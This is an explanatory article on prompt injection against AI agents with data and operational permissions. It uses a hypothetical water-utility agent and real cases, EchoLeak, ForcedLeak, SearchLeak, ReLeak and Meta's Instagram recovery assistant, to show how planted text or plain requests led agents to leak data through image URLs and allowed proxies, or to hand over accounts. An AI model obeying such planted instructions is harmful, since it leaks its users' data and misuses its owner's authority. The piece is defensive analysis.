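# Prompt injection in AI agents that control data and operational systems

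## How prompt injection uses an agent's permissions

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. The name dates from 2022. In the early cases, people mostly attacked chatbots they were using themselves, to get around content rules or read a developer's hidden instructions, and the attacks seldom caused damage outside the conversation.

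Attackers can do more with prompt injection when the target is an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions over several steps. It might search a mailbox, issue a refund or change a setting on a machine. The agent acts with permissions from its owner. A permission is any action on a resource that the agent's credentials or tools allow. Anyone who can get text into the model's input may be able to use those permissions without holding them.

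OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the software security organisation OWASP still called it an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). An agent's owner therefore can't count on blocking every attack, and the damage from one that succeeds depends a good deal on what the agent is able to do.

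### One step of an agent's work

A hypothetical water utility runs an agent that helps maintain its pumping stations. Staff and outside contractors report faults by filing tickets, which the agent reads. Someone with a contractor's login files a ticket about a noisy bearing on pump 3. Below the description of the noise, he adds a request for whatever software processes the ticket to send the pump's maintenance records to an outside email address and raise the pump's pressure setting.

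In the morning an engineer asks the agent to summarise the open tickets for pump 3. Before the model runs, ordinary software assembles its context, which is all the text the model sees at one step. The context holds the utility's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the engineer's question. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that gives the name of a tool and the values to use with it. In this case, those are the ticket reader and pump 3. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The utility's software receives the call, logs in to the ticket system with credentials it keeps for the agent, fetches the tickets and adds them to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context.

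This second run is the dangerous one because the context now contains both the engineer's question and the contractor's request. The model may output a summary or another tool call, and the software would execute that call in the same way as the first.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt contains the whole previous prompt followed by the latest tool results, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A planted sentence that enters at the second step is therefore still in the prompt at the fortieth, unless the software has condensed the conversation.

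The software that executes an agent's tool calls could refuse some of them. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of two agent frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether the agent may use the particular account or amount in a call. He gave LangChain a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the default code made the change in a mock merchant system. The same call failed after he put a checker in front of that system, with a list of verified accounts that the operator had written and the model could not alter.

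He wrote the bad call himself, so the demonstration shows how the frameworks handle such a call but not how often a model would produce one. The frameworks also leave it to developers to add their own checks. The same gap could affect the pumping station. A call that sets the pressure of pump 3 has the right form whether the idea came from the engineer or from the ticket, and it will go through unless someone at the utility has written a rule about pressures.

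### Who writes the planted text

In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user and types the text into the ordinary interface. In indirect prompt injection the attacker never touches the agent. He places the text in material that the agent will read while it works for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a ticket. (In OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* the plain term covers only this second kind, with a third party as the author.)

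Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that text on a web page, invisible to visitors, could steer the version of Bing Chat that read pages in Microsoft's browser. They explained that an attacker could leave such text on a public page for a search to retrieve, or email it to a mailbox that an assistant processes. They also observed that a model given only a goal might work out the actions itself, so the planted text did not need to specify every step.

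The contractor in the example didn't break into anything; he filed a ticket, which his login allows him to do. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this problem "authority mismatch". The author of a web page, for example, has the right to decide what the page contains, but not to redefine the task of an agent that reads it. Access control on the ticket system can't catch the problem, because the system correctly accepted a ticket from someone allowed to file it. Anything in the agent's context that someone other than its owner or user could have written is untrusted content, and this includes most of what a maintenance agent reads each day.

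Direct injection can also misuse an agent's permissions when the agent has more of them than the user. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example. A company gives an agent write access across its file systems to install security patches. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and, in the same request, to clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

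### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

A language model receives its context as one stream of tokens, or word fragments. Developers divide the stream with labels for different roles. Bolin explains that in the interface Codex uses, every item in the initial prompt has one of four roles, which indicates how much weight its content should have. In descending order of priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Tool results have their own marking. Models are trained to respect these labels and often do, but they process the labels as part of the same input, and no separate mechanism stops them from treating a sentence in a tool result as an order. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes this weakness to applications combining a developer's instructions and third parties' data in a single context, with no reliable way to preserve the boundary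 between them.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models' internal activations reflected how a text sounded far more strongly than the role label marking its source. They wrapped passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the activations. Because the words were identical under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the activations. They then took user messages from real conversations and labeled them as tool output. If the label determined how the models represented the text, the classifier should have identified the messages as tool output. Instead, on four models, it gave user text an average probability between 76 and 88%, and tool output never more than 20%.

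Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate also rose with the strength of the misreading, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar kinds of attack, which helps little against unfamiliar ones. They tested four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. The largest commercial systems may track sources better, but nobody outside the companies can run the same test on them, because it requires access to the models' internals.

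Prompt injection reminds many security engineers of SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. A website that looks up contractors by name may paste whatever a visitor types into a command in SQL, the language of databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then change the command and read or alter the database. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

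David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. He is technical director for platforms research at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, which published the piece in December 2025. SQL injection can be fixed, he points out, because a database engine inherently distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. He finds no such distinction inside a language model, where "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over instruction-like text in the data, mark the data sections, or scan for attacks. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but in his view they impose a concept of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that has neither.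 He considers filters for known phrases the weakest measure, because an attacker can keep rephrasing the attack.

He worries mostly about engineers who have dealt with SQL injection and expect to find an equivalent of the parameterised query, apply it and consider the problem solved. By his account, SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of websites whose builders had mostly ignored the risk, and it took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies put language models into most applications on the assumption that an equivalent fix exists.

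Whether the difference is permanent remains an open question. David C writes that prompt injection "may never" have a complete remedy, but this doesn't prove that it can't. Ye and colleagues list as an open research problem how design and training might give a model cleanly separate internal representations of each role. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the attack to deceiving an employee. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist such deception better than a human does, though not always at a cost that suits the application. Either advance would improve the boundary. The NCSC's point applies to agents deployed this year whether or not the difference is permanent, because current models don't enforce the boundary.

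### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different precedent for prompt injection, the confused deputy, which is a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating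 system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy had trouble identifying a faulty part. The code that wrote debugging output to a file chosen by the customer was correct when written, and became wrong only when someone later granted the licence. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only one of several sensitive files, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write.

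That diagnosis suggests a repair. Tymshare first added a command with which the compiler could "switch hats", so that it opened the debugging file on the customer's authority alone. With that command in use, the trick with the billing file would have failed. It soon turned out that some applications needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write there. The customer hands the compiler a capability for his own output file, the compiler holds another for the statistics file, and no one ever passes it a bare name to look up. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so he has nothing to hand over. (Hardy had an interest here, as senior architect of a company that sold an operating system built on capabilities, but the logic stands without him.)

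Like Hardy's compiler, an agent holds authority from its owner and takes text from strangers. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) is one of several recent works that describe agents as confused deputies, in Hardy's term. In the NCSC piece, David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed but a language model is "inherently confusable", which is a reason to think the old fix won't work for agents.

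In the compiler, one piece of code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model has no such separate pieces of code. When it emits a call to raise the pressure on pump 3, the call depends on the entire context, including both the engineer's question and the contractor's ticket, and nothing in the model records on whose behalf it acts. The ticket would also influence the model's answer if it were asked whose authority it was using.

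The software around the model can still limit an agent's permissions according to whose information it is processing. David C quotes with approval a rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, once the maintenance agent had opened a contractor's ticket, it could do only what a contractor may do. Contractors may not adjust the pumps, so the agent couldn't either. It could therefore no longer read a contractor's fault report and then adjust the pump, though that may be the task it was bought for.

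### The same ticket with three sets of permissions

For systems that keep their tools, David C estimates the potential damage as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool and interface the model can call. This estimate ignores how likely the model is to obey, which varies widely between models. It also overstates what many attackers can do, since they may have only one attempt and no view of the result. But it gives the owner an upper limit that can be worked out from a list of tools and credentials before the agent runs. The contractor's ticket can serve as the test without any changes.

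Suppose first that the agent can read tickets, manuals and pump records, and can answer engineers in a chat window. It can't carry out either half of the planted request, because it has no tool that sends email or writes to the pump's controller. The ticket may still lead the model to report that pump 3 needs a higher pressure setting, and an engineer who trusts the summary may make the change. Greshake and colleagues warned early on about this sort of harm, in which a model confidently gives a false summary. The harm depends on the engineer acting, though, and the engineer knows the pump and can check the original ticket.

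A tool labeled "read-only" may still send information out. For example, a tool that opens web pages sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the address in that request can contain information. OpenAI therefore counts following a link among the actions that can become dangerous once untrusted content is in the agent's context.

Next the utility adds email so that the agent can order spare parts. The agent can now carry out the first half of the request, so the maintenance records can leave the company. This requires two permissions, one to read the records and one to send messages outside. OpenAI describes such combinations in terms of a source, through which an attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The ticket was already a source, and the email tool adds the sink. Under the worst-case rule, the utility must also count harm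 beyond what this ticket requests. The agent could email out any file it can read, or send staff a false message from a genuine company address.

Finally, the utility lets the agent change the pressure setting, to spare engineers routine adjustments. The pump's controller is part of the utility's operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical processes. The second half of the request in the ticket had no effect before, but the agent now has a tool that can carry it out. The controller receives a well-formed command from an authorized account. Depending on the value and the state of the pipes, the command might do nothing, trip the pump, or burst a main. The log will show the maintenance agent adjusting a pump, as it is supposed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave records that look legitimate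 and delay detection.

An agent may also be able to reach more than its list of tools suggests. If the pressure tool's login works on every pump in the network, the utility has exposed every pump, even though the engineers intended the tool only for pump 3. The NCSC told organisations in interim advice of August 2026 to treat keys, access grants and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Under the rule of least privilege, a component holds only the permissions its present task needs, so the agent would get a login for one pump.

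The contractor's ticket can do more through the third version of the agent than through the first because the utility granted the agent more permissions. This is true even if the ticket's wording is the same and the model is no easier to fool. The utility can also restrict what the agent does with those permissions by adding a deterministic safeguard, a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. OpenAI compares this to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it has a system cap the amount. Similarly, the utility could have the controller reject any pressure outside a fixed range, though the ticket could still change the setting within that range.

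## EchoLeak and the office assistant that could read company files

In 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had about the same permissions as the version of the maintenance agent that can only read records and answer questions. It answered an employee's questions using whatever that employee could open, including emails, Teams chats and documents in SharePoint and OneDrive, and it couldn't send an email on its own. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, nevertheless found that an outsider could extract internal data through it by sending an employee one email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

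In a one-sentence description reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft attributes the leak to "AI command injection". Nearly everything else comes from the team that discovered the vulnerability. Ravia (2025) gives the team's account step by step in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add a threat model and a list of remedies in *EchoLeak*. They worked only from public material and didn't reproduce the attack, so their paper helps explain Ravia's account but can't confirm it.

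### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, software searches the material she can access, selects passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's context. Her mailbox is part of that material, so a stranger can add to it by emailing her.

Microsoft had a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections and keep them away from the model, but it let the researchers' email through. Ravia points out that such a classifier is hard to train because good collections of real attacks are scarce. The task is also hard because office email consists largely of people asking other people to do things, so a request isn't suspicious in itself.

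On Thursday the manager asks Copilot an ordinary question about a supplier's contract. The search returns the attacker's email along with the company's own documents. The attacker can't know what she will ask, but the researchers found they could write one email that matched questions on many subjects. Nothing at this stage kept text from outside the company separate from internal files. Reddy and Gujral classify this lack of separation as a violation of least privilege.

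The model now has the planted text, the manager's question, their earlier conversation and the contract in one context. It follows the planted text, picks out the most sensitive information it can find in that context and writes it into a web address in its answer. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more powerful program to fetch things for it, which makes Copilot the more powerful program, or "confused deputy".

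The two accounts differ on how much an attacker could get. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot access internal files. Ravia claims only that the attack could leak anything already in the context, such as the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved. By his account, what the manager loses depends largely on what she asks. A question about the office holiday calendar would expose much less than one about a planned acquisition.

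The data still had to leave the company, and a web address can carry it to whoever runs the site. Microsoft's software therefore removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but the filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link, so the researchers could get the data out if the employee clicked one. They then removed the need for a click by having Copilot include an image, which a browser fetches automatically.

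This ran into another safeguard, the page's content security policy, which lists the sites the browser may load images from. The list didn't include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

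Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but the planted text also stopped it from naming the email. The manager would have seen a plausible reply, perhaps with a broken image in it.

Neither Microsoft nor the researchers know of any customer who lost data this way. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on June 11. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Customers could hardly have checked for themselves, because so little of the attack was visible to them. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it worked against a commercial product in use, not because criminals had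 used it to steal data.

### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, Simon Willison named the combination that had made the theft possible in a post titled *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). He argues that an attacker can easily steal data through any agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He lists fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, including products from Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. Ravia's claim to a first is therefore limited. He says that earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page, or could extract only certain data.

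In EchoLeak, the private data were the manager's files, the untrusted content was an email that anyone could send, and the means of sending data out was an image. Removing any one of these would have stopped the theft, but it would also have made the assistant less useful to the manager.

Without access to private data, Copilot could still help her word a letter or explain a point of tax law, as any public chatbot can. It couldn't tell her what the company paid a supplier last year, which is the kind of question the company bought it to answer. Some risk would remain, because what she types into the chat may also be confidential. Letting Copilot read fewer folders is a less drastic measure. This doesn't prevent an attack, but as Reddy and Gujral observe, the assistant can only leak data it can access.

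To avoid untrusted content, Copilot would have to ignore all email from outside the company and any document an outsider had written. The manager could then search internal reports safely, but she couldn't ask for a summary of the week's mail or find out whether a supplier had confirmed a delivery date.

Reddy and Gujral propose a milder rule, under which Copilot answers from internal sources by default and uses outside material only when the user explicitly asks. They write that EchoLeak would fail "by design" if Copilot never used email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. But the manager may want to know whether a supplier's quote fits her budget, which requires using internal and outside material together. The rule also requires a provenance label recording where each passage came from, because employees forward outside emails and paste them into internal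 documents. In their table of defences, which is theoretical, Reddy and Gujral mark an internal-only default as insufficient against the complete zero-click attack. They don't explain how this fits with "by design", though a default that users can override is weaker than a ban.

The manager would lose the least if Copilot had no way to send data out. It could still read everything, including outside email, and compare the quote with the budget. Its answers would contain no images from other sites or working links to them, and it would have no tool that contacts an outside server. She might miss the links. The data would still leave if she copied a planted address into her browser by hand, but that attack is much less reliable than one that needs no action from her.

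Software companies understandably prefer this last option. According to Willison, they fixed almost all the earlier cases promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data had left.

They could also keep all three elements and try harder to detect attacks. Ravia ends his account by recommending real-time guardrails that Aim Labs developed for this purpose. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of such products, whose vendors tend to claim that they catch about 95% of attacks, and he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. His objection is strong for an assistant that reads email, because an attacker can send 100 planted emails for almost nothing and five would get through.

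### Two agents that read public forms

An attacker can use any channel that accepts text from strangers, not just an employee's mailbox like the one Copilot read. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, works with a company's customer records. Some of those records come from a form on the company's public website, where potential customers leave their details. In 2025 the security firm Noma found that a visitor could put instructions in the form. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* (2025) that the instructions took effect when an employee later asked the agent about that entry. The agent then put other people's contact details in the address of an image, much as Copilot had done.

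Salesforce also had a list of trusted sites, and the safeguard worked as written, but the list was out of date. One domain on it had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce recovered the domain and began to enforce its list of trusted addresses on agents' output, Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reported.

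The Copilot Studio flaw CVE-2026-21520 allowed a more direct attack. Companies use Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product, to build their own agents, which they can connect to actions such as sending email. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how text entered in a SharePoint form could trigger these actions and send customer data to an attacker's address. The official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. It includes a January 24, 2026, assessment by the US cyber security agency CISA, which listed no exploitation but considered the attack automatable.

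Here the data left through a permission that the agent's owner had granted on purpose, which makes it much harder to remove. An agent whose job is to answer people who fill in a form is useless if it can't send email. Limiting it to the address given in the form wouldn't help, because the attacker filled in the form with his own address. The owner would have to control what the agent puts in the message, or block its access to other customers' records while it writes one.

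### What a patch to one exit leaves in place

Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak was a list of trusted web addresses, which does not restrict email. In April 2026 Security Boulevard reported that researchers had again put instructions in a public Agentforce form, and that this time the agent returned customer data by email. The form was the same kind as in ForcedLeak, and the agent could still read the records.

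Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, published in June 2026 after Microsoft had patched the flaw. The attack started with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained the attacker's text. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot's search page treated the text as her own request. Copilot could then search her mailbox and put what it found, such as the subject line of an email containing a security code, into the address of an image. Microsoft's software neutralised such images only after the answer was complete, by which time the browser had fetched them. The content security policy allowed requests to Microsoft's Bing, which could be made to fetch an outside address, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

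Keeping outside email away from internal files would have stopped EchoLeak but not SearchLeak. The SearchLeak link might arrive by email, but Copilot took the planted text from the address the employee clicked, not from a message it had retrieved. To keep untrusted content out of an assistant and stop data from leaking, defenders have to find every route in and out.

On December 3, 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on the same product. Simonovich (2026) presents them in *ReLeak* as a sequel, and each starts with an email, as EchoLeak did. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address in one attack, a link in a saved file in another, and code in the third. Microsoft had stated in its documentation that the isolated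 environment for code blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft patched the three flaws between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knows of no one who exploited them.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to be pessimistic. Still, including SearchLeak, four new ways to get data out of Copilot emerged in the eighteen months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

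The patches help because an attacker who gets instructions into the assistant the same way must now find a new way to send data out. Microsoft also fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so every customer got the fix without doing anything. But as the product grows, so does the number of ways to send data out. An assistant that can save files or run code has more of them than one that only displays text, and customers want those features.

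A vendor also can't block data leaks in software it doesn't control. Many companies now build their own agents, connecting tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data. Willison warns that these companies can assemble the trifecta without noticing. In one case he cites, a single MCP connector from GitHub, the code-hosting service, had all three elements. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing what it had read.

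Blocking all outgoing data would stop an attacker from using the planted email to get the contract, but the email would remain in the finance manager's search results and could still affect what Copilot tells her. If she asks for a supplier's bank details and Copilot takes them from that email, she will send the payment to the attacker herself, without any data having to leave the company.

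## Meta's support assistant and the power to reset accounts

In March 2026 Meta rolled out a support assistant on Facebook and Instagram that could change who was able to log in to a user's account. Copilot could leak an employee's files but couldn't do this. That spring attackers used Meta's assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. They could type their requests directly into the support chat, so they didn't need to plant text in an email or a form.

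### Six weeks of password resets

Recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), a blog post that Krebs on Security (2026) quotes. Meta hoped to speed this up with an AI agent, and announced in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that it was testing an assistant on Facebook that could help people recover accounts. In March, Meta (2026) extended the assistant to both apps and listed password resets among the actions it could take, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. It had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, starting with "select cases" in the United States and Canada. These users need the help most, but they can't prove their identity in the usual way.

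The abuse began on April 17, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* dates the first mention of the method on Telegram to late March. Krebs on Security describes a video in which an attacker asks the assistant to link his own email address to someone else's account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. Receiving the code let him reset the password, although it proved only that he could read his own email.

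Instructions for the attack spread on Telegram over the last weekend of May, and attackers began taking over well-known accounts. The Obama White House account, inactive since 2017, posted an AI-generated image with a pro-Iranian message. Attackers also defaced the account of John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* names the cosmetics chain Sephora as another victim. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors pay for, and claimed to have taken a number of them with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Jane Wong, a former Meta researcher who found her password changed and couldn't tell whether the cause was an attack or a glitch. People who had lost accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to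 reach a human at Meta.

Meta says it discovered the problem on May 31 and disabled the tool the same day. But The Decoder dates an emergency fix to May 29, and The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports of attacks after Meta had declared the matter closed, so it is unclear exactly when the attacks ended.

Meta told Maine that the incident had affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state, but that figure is an upper bound. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how the company counted the 37 users there. It included people whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone), and whose accounts an outsider had "likely accessed". The real owners may have requested some of those resets.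 SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* gives the same caveat about the total. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports "at least 20,225", which wrongly presents the upper bound as a minimum.

### The check that failed

Meta wrote to Nebraska that "the tool itself worked properly" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". A person asking for a reset link could supply an email address, but the system did not properly check it against the address on the account. It therefore sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the account.

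Outsiders have only Meta's explanation of the bug, but it fits what happened to accounts with two-factor authentication. Attackers could trigger password resets for these accounts too, but they couldn't get in. The login page still required the second factor, and they couldn't use the assistant to remove that requirement. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers themselves said their method failed on every account with this protection. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) carries a correction to the same effect. Both contradict The Decoder's report that the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication entirely.

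"Worked properly" is still a generous description, because Meta had let an agent start a password reset using an address from the chat and relied on one comparison elsewhere to catch a wrong address. Mellafe Zuvic's mock merchant system had the same weakness.

A working check would have stopped the attack even after the model accepted the attacker's request. The model would have output a tool call with the account name and the attacker's email address. Regardless of the conversation, the recovery service would have compared that address with the one in the account's record and refused the request because they differed. Arguing with the model would not have helped, because it could only send the same call again. If the attacker had given the owner's real address instead, the link would have gone to the owner. Meta promised to repair this comparison before relaunching the tool.

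Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* proposes a stricter rule. With each call, the service also receives the identity of the logged-in user, and it rejects the change unless that user owns the account. The identity comes from the login, so the chat can't alter it. This works well for a logged-in user who wants to change her own address.

It works badly for someone who is locked out, because she has no authenticated session. If she has also lost her old mailbox, she will fail Meta's comparison too. The service then needs some other proof of ownership that a stranger can't supply. The Decoder suggests a notification to a device the owner has already verified. Location is much weaker proof. Engadget reports that the attackers used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the account's owner. In its March announcement,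 Meta had described an AI system that stopped a takeover partly by noticing a login from a new place. Meta also had an automated identity check that used selfie videos, and The CyberSec Guru reported that attackers fooled it with AI-generated clips made from the victims' public photos. The claim is plausible because Instagram accounts often contain pictures of their owners, but it needs some caution because the blog was wrong about two-factor authentication.

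Better monitoring might have shortened the episode. Meta's figure averages about 460 accounts a day from April 17 to May 31. Meta should have tracked how many reset links went to addresses not on file, because the correct number was zero. Stack Overflow argues that someone should have noticed one privileged action firing repeatedly for unrelated accounts, but a recovery tool does that on a normal day.

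### Whether it was prompt injection

Willison (2026) wrote on June 1 that the case "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection. He blamed Meta for connecting its support system to a chatbot that could "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". The CyberSec Guru uses the term "prompt injection" in its headline, and The Decoder calls the incident prompt injection "at its core", arguing that a model can't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious instruction.

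The Decoder is right that the model couldn't tell, but the usual explanation, that a model mistakes data for a command, doesn't apply. That happened in EchoLeak, where Copilot treated a stranger's email as a command. Meta's assistant received a command from its user, through the channel for users' commands, and Meta had built it to handle commands of that kind. The problem was that the user didn't own the account. A locked-out owner with a new email address could have sent exactly the same message, so the assistant couldn't have told the owner from the thief by the wording.

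One can still call this direct prompt injection, but the name matters mainly because it suggests a remedy. A model that resisted every hidden instruction would still have handed over the accounts, because the attackers hid nothing, and a filter for planted text would have found none.

A model strict enough to refuse a stranger asking for an ordinary user's account would also refuse many real owners, and most of the 20,225 were presumably ordinary users. A model might well refuse a stranger who wants the Obama White House account, so Stack Overflow may go too far in saying that a more capable one "would have handed over the same accounts with better grammar". People trick human support staff into giving up accounts too, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security, though Stack Overflow imagines a human support worker who senses something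 wrong and refuses. Instagram had few such staff, according to The CyberSec Guru.

The ownership check would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot opened the files on behalf of a manager who was entitled to see them. It would also fail if a logged-in Instagram user asked an assistant to summarise her messages and one of them contained a planted request to change her email address. The check would pass because the session and the account are both hers. Stack Overflow presents planted-text attacks as a more sophisticated version of the Instagram attack, but its ownership rule stops only the Instagram attack. A company that calls both "prompt injection" could buy protection against planted text and wrongly believe it had also stopped strangers from asking the assistant to change someone else's account.

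### Orders and refunds

On June 3, three days after disabling the recovery tool, Meta opened its Business Agent to businesses of all sizes worldwide (Meta, 2026). The agent talks to a business's customers on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. It can book appointments and close sales, and it connects to systems such as Shopify, which runs online shops, and Zendesk, which handles customer support. More than a million businesses were already using a Business Agent.

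Meta (2026) lists looking up an order and confirming a payment in its developer documentation as examples of what the agent can do through a business's own software. The examples don't include refunds, but a business can connect its own systems, including one that issues refunds. Stack Overflow warns that refunds could go to the wrong party and that strangers could reroute orders.

Zernio's *Create a connector tool*, a guide for developers who connect the agent to other software, explains that Meta builds the request to the business's system "from the conversation". Each connected tool also has a setting for whether the customer must authenticate. Zernio marks this setting as optional, so a developer can create a tool without considering it.

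Suppose a shop's agent can change delivery addresses, and someone asks it on WhatsApp to send order 1042 to a new address. Anyone can type an order number and an address, so the shop's software should treat neither as evidence of who is writing. It should get the customer's identity from the WhatsApp account that sent the message, or from a login, then look up who placed order 1042 and refuse if the two don't match. The software needs this check even after a login, because if the order system accepts any order number, a customer logged in to their own account can redirect a stranger's parcel.

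A refund needs the same comparison, plus three facts from the shop's records: what the buyer paid, whether the shop has already refunded it, and which card was charged. If refunds can only go back to that card, a stranger who passes the ownership check still can't collect the money, just as a thief who can't read the owner's email can't use a reset link sent to the address on file. Some buyers will have closed the card and will need the refund sent to another. Stack Overflow would put payments behind human approval or a hard rule, and a request to refund a different card is a good one for a person to review.

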